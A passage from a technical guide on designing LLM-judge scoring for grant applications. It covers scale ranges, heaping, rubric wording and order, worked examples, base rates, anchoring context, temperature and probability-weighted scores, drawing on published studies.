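People also read meaning into the numbers on a scale. In a survey reported in *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991), 1,032 German adults rated their success in life from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the numbers ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a value from 0 to 5. When they ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose an equivalent value, from −5 to 0. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people take "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it appears next to a 0, but outright failure when it appears next to a −5.

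People's reluctance to give themselves a negative mark could also explain the survey results, so Schwarz and colleagues asked 22 students to interpret someone else's answers. Students who read that a man had rated his satisfaction with his health at −4 on the centred scale guessed that he had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month. Those who read the equivalent answer, 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, guessed 1.0 times. Schwarz and colleagues advise starting the scale at zero when it measures the strength of a single attribute, and running it from negative to positive when it measures a pair of opposites.

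The direction of the effect in people varies. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) asked people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain whether the effects of climate change would be "extremely negative", "extremely positive" or somewhere in between. For the effect on people in the world, 82% chose a value below the midpoint on a scale from −5 to 5, but only 71% did on a scale from 0 to 10. Negative numbers thus made people more likely to choose the lower half of the scale, so the two versions are not interchangeable even for a two-sided attribute.

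Suspicion is also one-sided, though none of these studies tested it. In the grant programme's schema, it runs from no signs that a partner organisation is invented to strong signs. A scale from −5 to 5 would probably inflate the scores, because a judge that finds nothing wrong might return 0, the middle of the scale. This is an inference from toxicity, the only one-sided attribute in either model study, and Jo and colleagues caution that toxicity may differ from their other tasks in other ways. A centred scale suits customer satisfaction better, which Dimension Labs scores from −2 to 2, because a customer can be dissatisfied as well as satisfied.

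### The same five points with different numbers

A scale can also change its numbers while keeping its length. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small open models rate the coherence of news summaries on four versions of a five-point scale. Fujinuma compared the results with human ratings using rank correlation:

| Range | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B with contrastive decoding |
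|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 | 0.398 |

Models from the same family were biased toward the same digits, regardless of the summary. On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama models tended to give a 4 and Qwen models a 2. Fujinuma uses the term "score range bias" for this sensitivity to the numbers on the scale.

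The proposed remedy, contrastive decoding, uses a smaller model from the same family to cancel the shared preference. It chooses the score with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{main}}-\lambda\log p_{\text{assistant}}$$

where each *p* is the probability that a model gives to that score, and λ sets how strongly the smaller model counts. Suppose the main model gives 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4, while the assistant gives them 0.7 and 0.1 (invented figures). With λ at 0.5, the values are −0.51 for 4 and 0.24 for 5, so the method chooses 5. The assistant's strong preference for 4 counts as a habit of the family, and the method discounts it.

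This method raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation over the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438. Llama-3.1-8B, paired with a 1B model, improved on the two ranges where it had been weakest but got slightly worse on the other two. The assistant model has to be chosen carefully, since a 7B assistant lowered the 14B model's correlation on the 1–5 scale to 0.282. The method also requires token probabilities from both models and some human-scored texts to set λ. It is simpler to use the range that works best for a given model, which was 1–5 for the 7B and 14B Qwen models and 3–7 for Llama-3.1-8B.

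Unusual limits can change scores far more. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the scale from 0–5 to 6.0–7.0 moved 16.0% of scores by more than 10 points out of 100. Changing it instead to an equally wide scale from 6.2 to 7.2 moved 81.5%. A preference for whole numbers could explain the jump, because a judge that gives the best answers a 7 would place them only 80% of the way up the 6.2–7.2 scale. Awkward limits do not always have this effect, as a scale from 1.3 to 2.04 caused no unusual problems. Chance also affects these figures. Kim and colleagues report two sets of results for a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, and on one benchmark the share of scores that moved was 28.8% in one set and 13.8% in the other.

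### Short scales and fine scales

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether models score more like people on a short scale or a fine one. Li and colleagues found that the models' average scores agreed best with the human averages on a 0–5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales did slightly better. The mean absolute error, in points on a 1–7 scale, was 0.43 for 0–100 and 0.44 for 0–1, compared with 0.51 for 1–7 and 0.58 for −3 to 3.

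The studies differ in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Vaugrante and Hagendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 150, from six benchmarks | 1,022 short sentences |
| Attributes | Similarity, toxicity, moral judgement, truthfulness, quality of answers and summaries | Sentiment and toxicity |
| Judges | Six models with reasoning turned off | Ten mostly newer reasoning models |
| Human scores | Twelve people rated every item on every scale | Ten or fifteen people rated each sentence from 1 to 7 |
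| Fractions | Allowed on all scales | Only on the 0–1 scale |
| Main measure here | Intraclass correlation | Mean absolute error |

Differences in how the studies treated fractions could explain much of the disagreement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared each model score with an average of human ratings, such as 4.3, which a judge restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 7 cannot return. If the human averages were spread evenly, even a perfect judge would miss them by 0.25 points on average. On the scale from 0 to 100, the same judge would miss by about 0.015 points. The measured difference between these scales was only 0.08 points, so the finer scale's advantage may come entirely from less rounding. Li and colleagues removed this advantage by allowing fractions such as 4.3 on every scale.

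The poor result for 0–10 in Li and colleagues' study may also be partly due to the human raters, who scored the items afresh on each scale. Agreement among the six men dropped from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The best scale also varied by benchmark, with agreement highest on 0–100 for sentence similarity (0.928) and on 0–10 for MT-Bench answers (0.570). Each of these comparisons covers only 25 items, so small differences mean little.

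No scale produced high agreement between models and people on open-ended quality. Depending on the scale, agreement was between 0.47 and 0.57 on MT-Bench and between 0.46 and 0.58 on summaries. Changing the range alone therefore can't be relied on to make quality scores trustworthy.

### The scale compared with the prompt and the model

Vaugrante and Hagendorff also varied the prompt and the model, which puts the effect of the scale in proportion. They measured how much the average difference from the human scores changed when they altered one choice and kept the others fixed:

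| Choice varied | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 |

These changes are in points on a scale from 1 to 7, so most are small. Most of the effect of the choice of scale on toxicity scores came from the −3 to 3 scale, and excluding it reduces the effect from 0.19 to 0.07.

The prompts had three levels of detail. The shortest gave the task and the scale, the middle one added instructions and three examples, and the longest explained each value and included more examples and a procedure for reasoning. On toxicity, agreement with people (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest, largely because detailed prompts improved the scores given on the scale from −3 to 3. On sentiment, agreement stayed at about 0.96.

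No model was consistently the best. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on 0–100. GLM-5.3 ranked first for toxicity in four combinations of scale and prompt, and ninth in two others. A model chosen as a judge on one scale may therefore be the wrong choice for another. Most models tended to score either too high or too low, and averaging three models reduced the average deviation by 35% on toxicity and 37% on sentiment.

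A second experiment shows that prompt detail can change the kind of error a judge makes without much effect on how often it errs. The same ten models judged whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were right, with the correct answers provided. On average, they were correct 96.5% of the time. Wrong answers that they accepted made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. That difference could matter more than the overall error rate for a programme that uses scores to reject applications. Reducing the models' reasoning effort had little effect on either figure.

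### Heaping and crowding

A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 whole numbers, but models use few of them. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) calls this heaping, a term from survey research for answers that pile up on particular values. When Llama-3.3-70B rated the negativity of political advertisements from 1 to 9, it gave most of them a 1 or an 8. On longer scales, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. Their training text may be one cause. Licht and colleagues found that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in a large collection of training text, compared with about 1 million times for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

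Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, counted the values that six models used to state their confidence in their own answers. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68.4% of questions, although it was right on only 79% of those. When the bottom of the scale was raised to 60, responses still clustered near the top. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than 0–100 did, while a scale from 0 to 5 did worst. The best range may be different for rating a text than for stating confidence in an answer, but the grant programme's AI-likelihood field also asks for a percentage, so its scores could cluster in a similar way.

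Heaping scores on a few values creates ties. Even if a judge spread 3,000 applications evenly over 20 values, 150 would share each score. With heaping, the most common values would hold many more, so a small change to a cut-off could add or remove hundreds of applications at once.

Different models cluster their scores in different parts of the scale. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models rate solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The Qwen judges gave scores close to 10, which left little room to tell good solutions from better ones, while the GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites studies that found scores clustered towards the middle instead. A histogram of a few hundred scores would show which pattern a programme's judge follows.

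Heaping distorts the distances between scores more than their ranking. On the political advertisements, Licht and colleagues compared model scores with scores derived from human judgements. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B ranked the advertisements almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91. But Llama's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than twice Qwen's 0.13. Llama's scores could be used to choose the most negative advertisements, but not to measure how much more negative one is than another.

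A model's token probabilities can restore some of the missing detail. If a model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, its most likely answer is 7, but the average weighted by probability is 7.1. Licht and colleagues found that such averages generally improved the scores. They made little improvement for Llama-3.3-70B, which put almost all its probability on one value. Commercial services report few of the probabilities, if any. For more than 90% of texts, the probabilities reported for GPT-4o left out at least one of the nine possible scores.

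Another way to avoid heaping is to ask which of two texts has more of the attribute and compute scores from many such comparisons. This works well with human raters, but Licht and colleagues found that with models it was usually no better than weighted scores, and it requires many more calls. A small model trained on about 2,000 human comparisons matched or beat almost all the prompted models on ranking, so training one is an option for a programme that has already collected such comparisons.

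### Choosing a scale

The evidence rules out some poor ranges but does not identify a single best one. Scales for suspicion, relevance and AI likelihood should start at 0, defined as the absence of the attribute. The limits should be familiar round numbers. For quality, a scale from 0 to 5 with decimals is closest to the one that did best in Li and colleagues' study, and decimals reduce the rounding that whole numbers would cause. A judge may still not use the decimals, so the programme should check which values the judge returns.

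The choice of scale also depends on how the score will be used. Three to five described categories are enough to sort applications into "read first", "read later" and "check", and extra digits would suggest a precision that the judge lacks. Ranking 3,000 applications requires more distinct values and a rule for ties that does not depend on the order in which the applications arrived. AI likelihood is a special case because people can check a percentage against texts of known origin. A score from 0 to 5 would first have to be converted to a probability.

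The programme should keep the same scale for the whole round and store it with the scores. If it later changes the scale, it should set a new cut-off from applications that people have scored, because dividing the old cut-off by ten assumes that the judge behaves the same way on both scales. Jo and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis on at least one other scale. The programme could score 200 applications from 0 to 5 and again from 0 to 100, and count how many cross the cut-off. It should also score them twice on the same scale to see how many cross by chance. If many more cross when the scale changes, staff should read the applications near the cut-off themselves.

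## How wording, rubrics and added context change the score

Two programmes can use the same scale for the same field and still measure different things, because the field's name and description also act as instructions. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) reports a test that changed only one field name, from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while that of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. The effect on scores may be smaller, because scoring is a different task and its field names are usually shorter.

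Field descriptions can have larger effects. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, had ten configurations of GPT and Claude models sort 48 workplace messages by the structure of their argument. The categories had invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model could learn what they meant only from the definitions. Without definitions, most models were correct about 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. With definitions in the field's description, accuracy ranged from 54% to 100%. Moving the definitions to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, made little difference for most models but raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 77% to 90%.

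Lin then put correct definitions in the system prompt and wrong ones in the schema. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1% and GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 100% to 73.3%, but GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points. If the grant programme revised a definition in its prompt but not in the schema, its scores could follow either version, depending on the model. Lin advises keeping each definition in one place.

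### Three descriptions of suspicion

The programme could define its suspicion field in any of these ways (all invented, on a short scale so that every point can have a definition):

```
A. "Suspicion, 0-4"

B. "Signs of fraud, 0-4"

C. "Evidence within the application that the partner
    organisation is invented.
    0 = Gives an address, a registration number and a contact
        person; no contradictions about the partner.
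    1 = One of these details is missing; no contradictions.
    2 = Two or three are missing; no contradictions.
    3 = One contradiction, such as two founding dates.
    4 = Two or more contradictions.
    null = The application names no partner."
```

With description A, the model has to infer what the programme suspects and what would count as evidence. Description B limits the subject to fraud but leaves unclear whether a padded budget or copied text counts. The score could also stand for how likely fraud is, how serious it would be or how many signs there are. An application with one clear sign of a small fraud would rank above one with faint signs of a large fraud if the score measures likelihood, but below it if the score measures seriousness.

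Description C answers those questions, and anyone with the application can check whether a 3 is correct. But a careful forger who supplies all three details gets 0, and a real village association without a registration number gets 1. The steps between scores may not be equal, so an average is hard to interpret. The score describes the text, so the programme would have to look up some partners in a company register to find out how often a partner that scores 3 is invented.

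There appears to be no controlled test of how different descriptions of suspicion change the score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. In its experiment, a model repeatedly chose between the same two business descriptions. Asking which was "better written" shifted the choice by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with asking which was more likely to succeed or which was the better idea. The last two questions gave almost the same result. The shift is not in itself an error, because the better-written description may not be the one more likely to succeed. But it shows that a vague word like "quality" is risky, because a model could take it to mean any of the three.

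Rewording a question without changing its meaning also affected the choice. Restructuring the clauses moved it by 8 to 28 points relative to other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no clear difference. Assigning the model a role had the largest effect, with an 85-point difference between "environmental activist" and "founder" on which business was more likely to succeed. These figures come from one pair of texts with 20 answers per condition, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere, but adding "you are a fraud investigator" to a prompt is likely to change the suspicion scores.

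### Labels and direction

There seems to be no test that changes only the words attached to points on a scale, such as "weak" or "excellent". Camuffo and colleagues compared answer formats, using the claim that one of two business models was better than the other. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No" when the options were yes and no, but leaned towards agreement on a five-point scale and on a scale from 0 to 100.

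The direction of the numbers has had a more careful test. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed rubrics so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", with the criteria unchanged. They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6, and counted how often they matched the originals. Judges also vary when nothing changes, so the researchers ran the original prompt a second time for comparison. These are results for four of their seven judges on a collection of news summaries:

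| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98% | 81% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 would look equally sensitive to direction without the repeated run. Across five benchmarks, reversing the direction reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. On summaries, for six of the seven judges, reversal had the least effect on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source text, and the most on coherence or relevance.

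Kim and colleagues also averaged the scores from the two directions. Agreement with human ratings improved in 13 of 14 comparisons, with the rank correlation rising by at most 0.04. Averaging doubles the number of calls, and it would probably help a little even if both calls used the same direction.

Asking "how trustworthy" instead of "how suspicious" changes more than the direction of the scale. A two-line application may give no grounds for either suspicion or trust, so it could score low on both. Subtracting its suspicion score from the maximum would wrongly make it look trustworthy. No study seems to have compared scores from the two questions. *DeFrame* (2026) compared positive and negative wordings in other tasks and found no consistent direction of effect. Models showed more bias under negative wording on one benchmark and gave more harmful responses under positive wording on another.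 The programme should therefore keep to one question and not convert old trust scores into suspicion scores.

### The order and names of the score options

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested features of a scoring prompt that ought to be irrelevant. Five judges scored answers from 1 to 5 with a rubric that ran from the lowest score to the highest. The researchers then changed the order of the rubric, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a model answer marked as worth 5. The table gives the share of scores that changed for the strongest and weakest of the judges, on 2,780 answers:

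| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric runs from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Rubric in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Letters E to A | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Roman numerals i to v | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Model answer worth 5 added | 45.5% | 36.5% |

Some of these scores would probably have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Li and colleagues set the judges' randomness setting to zero but do not report how often a score changed when they ran the same prompt twice. In the reversal study by Kim and colleagues, repeated runs at that setting disagreed on between 2% and 36% of items, depending on the judge and benchmark.

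Reordering and relabelling had little effect on agreement with people. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the ordinary prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four variants. The changes matter more to an applicant near a cut-off than to the overall ranking. Li and colleagues recommend trying descending rubrics or letter grades, but the gains are small and depend on the model. On the two collections that have human scores, a descending rubric raised GPT-4o's correlation on both, while Qwen3-8B's rose on one and fell on the other.

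Order matters partly because some judges favour options in a particular position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) presented a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first, and GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

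Averaging scores over several orders raised the strongly biased judges' correlation with human ratings by up to 0.083. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and random orders generally worked as well as balanced ones. A judge without much position bias gains little from the extra calls, so testing for the bias first is worthwhile.

### Worked examples

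Developers add scored examples to a prompt to show the judge what a given score looks like. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) explains that an example from the same category should anchor the scale and reduce variation between queries. But an example can also pull scores towards its own. Li and colleagues began their study after finding that adding one answer worth 4 to the prompt of a financial-advice judge changed the scores of unrelated answers. In their experiments, model answers marked 1 to 4 drew several judges' scores towards the mark shown. One marked 5 did not have this effect and gave some of the best agreement with human scores.

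That result may not carry over to grant applications. Li and colleagues' model answers addressed the same question as the answer being scored, so the judge could compare the two directly. A judge scoring an application on urban transport can't compare it in the same way with an excellent application on coral reefs.

The mix of accepted and rejected examples in the prompt can also change the verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos after seeing four examples with verdicts. The same 200 answers were used throughout, and humans accepted 56.5% of them. The model accepted between 55% and 58% when one or two of the examples were acceptances, but 86% when three were. With three, it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only 7. A second collection showed the same pattern, with acceptance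 jumping to about 20 points above the human rate.

Using mostly rejected examples caused no matching drop. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept, so a few rejections only offset this. However, they tested only one set of mostly accepted examples, and its mix of question types was also different. Tests with a single example show an effect in the same direction but do not confirm its size.

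*Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) also found that examples did not consistently lower average scores, even though each set included an article with the lowest grade. The examples did tend to widen the range of scores an article received. If the grant programme uses examples, it should balance good and bad applications and try several sets, because the effect of one set can depend on which applications it happens to contain.

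### A stated base rate

A developer might also give the judge the base rate, which is how common the attribute is. Suppose a judge gives an application an AI likelihood of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, using a base rate of 50%. If models actually write only 10% of applications, the starting odds should be 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The application's odds then become 4 to 9, a likelihood of 31%.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models make this adjustment when they judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Base models, which have only been trained on large amounts of text, shifted their odds too little. Most of their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants, shifted them too much. In the example above, a model that shifts too much would give the application less than 31%.

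Telling a model what share of the studies were relevant had little effect on its decisions in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026). Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini decided which studies were relevant to five research reviews, where the true share ranged from 2.9% to 53%. When each study had its own call, adding a sentence that gave this share changed 0.9% to 2.3% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions and 0.5% to 6.3% of GPT-5-mini's, in no consistent direction.

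The two results are compatible because Hida and colleagues counted yes-or-no decisions, which change only if a case was already close to the decision threshold, whereas Laubrock measured the odds behind the answers. Neither result supports using a stated base rate to correct scores. It is safer to leave the base rate out of the prompt and adjust scores afterwards, if needed, using applications whose status is known.

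### Context that should not matter

An application's score should not depend on an earlier judge's opinion of it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about earlier attempts changes a model's score. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers, from 0 to 5. Each model scored each text under three conditions: with no history, with a note that the text was a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

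The table compares the full history with no history, over more than 185,000 valid scores. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in average score | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
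| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop in average score was statistically distinguishable from zero for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The two increases in acceptance could be chance.

GPT-4.1 gave one story an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when it was presented as a revision and 4.36 when it came with an earlier score. Varying that earlier score between 1.0 and 3.9 made almost no difference, so the drop may have a cause other than anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a person's estimate. Every earlier score was below the threshold, and the model may have inferred that someone had already rejected the story. The experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt field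 that came with it. On a summary, the size of the earlier score did have some effect.

Telling the judge to ignore the history did not remove its effect. On that summary, the history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning to disregard it, and 0.63 with an instruction to analyse each criterion first.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 human-labelled messages from a company's compliance system. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of an older classifier's mistakes when it did not see the old label, but only 11.3% when it did. On messages that the classifier had originally got right, showing a wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. The warning helped here. With it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the wrong label. Because the warning failed in the other setting, it is safer to leave earlier scores out of the prompt, including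 when an applicant resubmits.

Other texts in the same prompt can also influence a decision. When Hida and colleagues put 20 studies into each call instead of one, 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions changed, as did 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. Llama included more studies in the four reviews where few were relevant, but its inclusion rate fell by 25 percentage points in the one where about half were relevant. It may have tended towards accepting a moderate share of each batch, though the experiment does not establish the cause.

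Names are harder to remove because they are often part of the text. Camuffo and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed one of the two business models. Either famous name shifted the choice by 12 to 13 percentage points relative to the unknown one. They treat this as a halo effect, in which fame influences the rating of an unrelated quality. But the question was which business was more likely to succeed, and a rich backer can be evidence of that. The shift would be more clearly an error if the question had been about the business model alone.

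This result is also limited because it rests on the same pair of texts and 20 answers per condition. Even with an identical prompt, the probability GPT-4o gave one option ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 runs, so a single answer would not reveal a 12-point shift. Still, the grant programme has little to lose by hiding applicants' and backers' names when it scores the strength of a research plan. The suspicion field requires the partner's name, so the two scores would need separate calls.

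### When rubrics help

A rubric helps most when the judge could not otherwise know what the programme means. In an extreme case, Lin used invented categories, and defining them took some models from guessing to perfect accuracy. The high agreement among human raters on Fang and colleagues' study goals suggests that a rubric can also make people's ratings more consistent.

Criteria alone do not determine a score. Kim and colleagues' judges had the same criteria in both directions and still gave different scores. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, two models scored solutions to mathematics problems with different grading prompts. Changing the prompt raised or lowered the scores, but the rankings correlated above 0.9 when each solution's score was averaged over 64 calls. A new rubric could therefore leave the order of the grant applications almost unchanged and still move many of them across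 the cut-off.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend defining every point on the scale with concrete examples, a method that comes from research on human raters. Short examples of evidence, such as "two founding dates" in description C, make a definition specific without showing the judge a complete application and its score. Before the programme uses such a rubric, two staff members could separately apply it to 50 applications. If they disagree about what counts as a contradiction, the definition needs to be clearer. Rewriting it may not help if the two agree with each other but the judge's scores are consistently a point higher, in which case the programme should use the staff's scores to adjust the cut-off.

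## Repeated calls, different models and new model versions

An application's score can change even if the prompt, including the scale and rubric, stays the same. The same judge may give a different answer by chance when the programme calls it again, a different judge may be stricter, or the provider may replace the judge with a new version. Repeating the call and averaging the results reduces only the variation due to chance.

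### Asking the same judge again

A model doesn't always choose the most probable next token. How often it picks a less probable one depends on a setting called temperature:

$$p_T(s)=\frac{p(s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{s'}p(s')^{1/T}}$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the model's own probability for token *s* and *T* is the temperature. Suppose a judge gives quality scores of 6, 7 and 8 probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 (invented figures). At a temperature of 1, it returns each score with those probabilities. At 0.5, the formula squares and rescales them to 0.20, 0.78 and 0.02. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

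In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve open models rate chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The share of ratings that matched the answer's most common rating was 70% to 80% for the most consistent models and 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

Lowering the temperature makes repeated scores more consistent. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 chatbot answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of an answer's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 1.01 at temperature 1. Ranking the answers by average score was about equally accurate at all three temperatures.

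A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, as the rubric-reversal study by Kim and colleagues showed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a judge's verdict flipped between repeated trials. Reducing the temperature from 1 to 0 lowered the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The likely causes of the remaining flips are rounding differences and how providers batch requests, which developers can't control.

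Many newer models don't let developers set the temperature. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove temperature from their requests unless they turn reasoning off, which isn't possible with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports the setting either. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, warns that the setting is ignored, so a developer who asks for a temperature of 0 may not notice that it has no effect.

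The alternative is to call the judge several times and average the scores. Averaging *k* calls divides the variance due to chance by *k*. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, uses a standard formula for how dependable the average is:

$$\varphi(k)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rep}}/k}$$

The numerator is the variance between items, and σ²<sub>rep</sub> is the variance between repeated scores of the same item. In an invented example, if grant applications' quality scores have a variance of 100 and repeated scores of one application have a variance of 25, a single call has a dependability of 100/125, or 0.80. Averaging four calls raises it to 100/106.25, or 0.94, and further calls add little.

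Dependability measures only consistency. The judge that divided an application's word count by 20 would have a perfect dependability of 1.

Real judges can also be far more consistent than accurate. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), four commercial models scored the same material repeatedly at a temperature of 1. Chance-corrected agreement between a model's own answers ranged from 0.886 to 0.969, while agreement between single calls and human raters ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. Combining the calls helped little because the models kept making the same mistakes.

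### Reading a score from token probabilities

An alternative to repeated calls is the probability-weighted average that Licht and colleagues tested, also called the expected score:

$$E=\frac{\sum_s s\,p(s)}{\sum_s p(s)}$$

The denominator corrects for any probability the model gave to tokens that are not scores. Here are two applications on a scale from 0 to 5 (the figures are invented):

| | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Other tokens | Most probable score | Expected score |
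|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4 | 4.16 |
| Application B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.68 |

For A, the sum is 0.30 + 2.40 + 1.25 = 3.95, and dividing by 0.95 gives 4.16. The written scores would tie, but A has the higher expected score. If the model writes the score without reasoning beforehand, the expected score is the average the programme would approach if it repeated the call many times at a temperature of 1. Using the expected score therefore removes the chance variation in a single call, but not any tendency to score too high or too low.

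Girrbach and colleagues found many ties among the written scores they collected, because the scores clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen2.5 70B gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to answers that GPT-4 had rejected in favour of another. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. The 10-point scale reduced ties to 27.1%.

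They then tested three ways of using information inside the model, which they call latent ratings. One was the expected score. Another was the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the text was good. The table shows how often each method ranked the better of two answers first, averaged over ten benchmarks, with ties broken at random:

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Expected score | Probability of "yes" |
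|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% |

Expected scores helped three of the five judges. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, did not follow the instruction to return only a rating, so its probabilities were useless. The third method, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, reached 73% with Prometheus and 78% with Qwen3 14B, but it requires an open model and training data.

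The gain came mainly from breaking ties. For the three judges that expected scores had helped, expected and written scores correlated about equally well with ratings by people or GPT-4. For Qwen3 14B, expected scores correlated much less well (0.29, compared with 0.53 for written scores).

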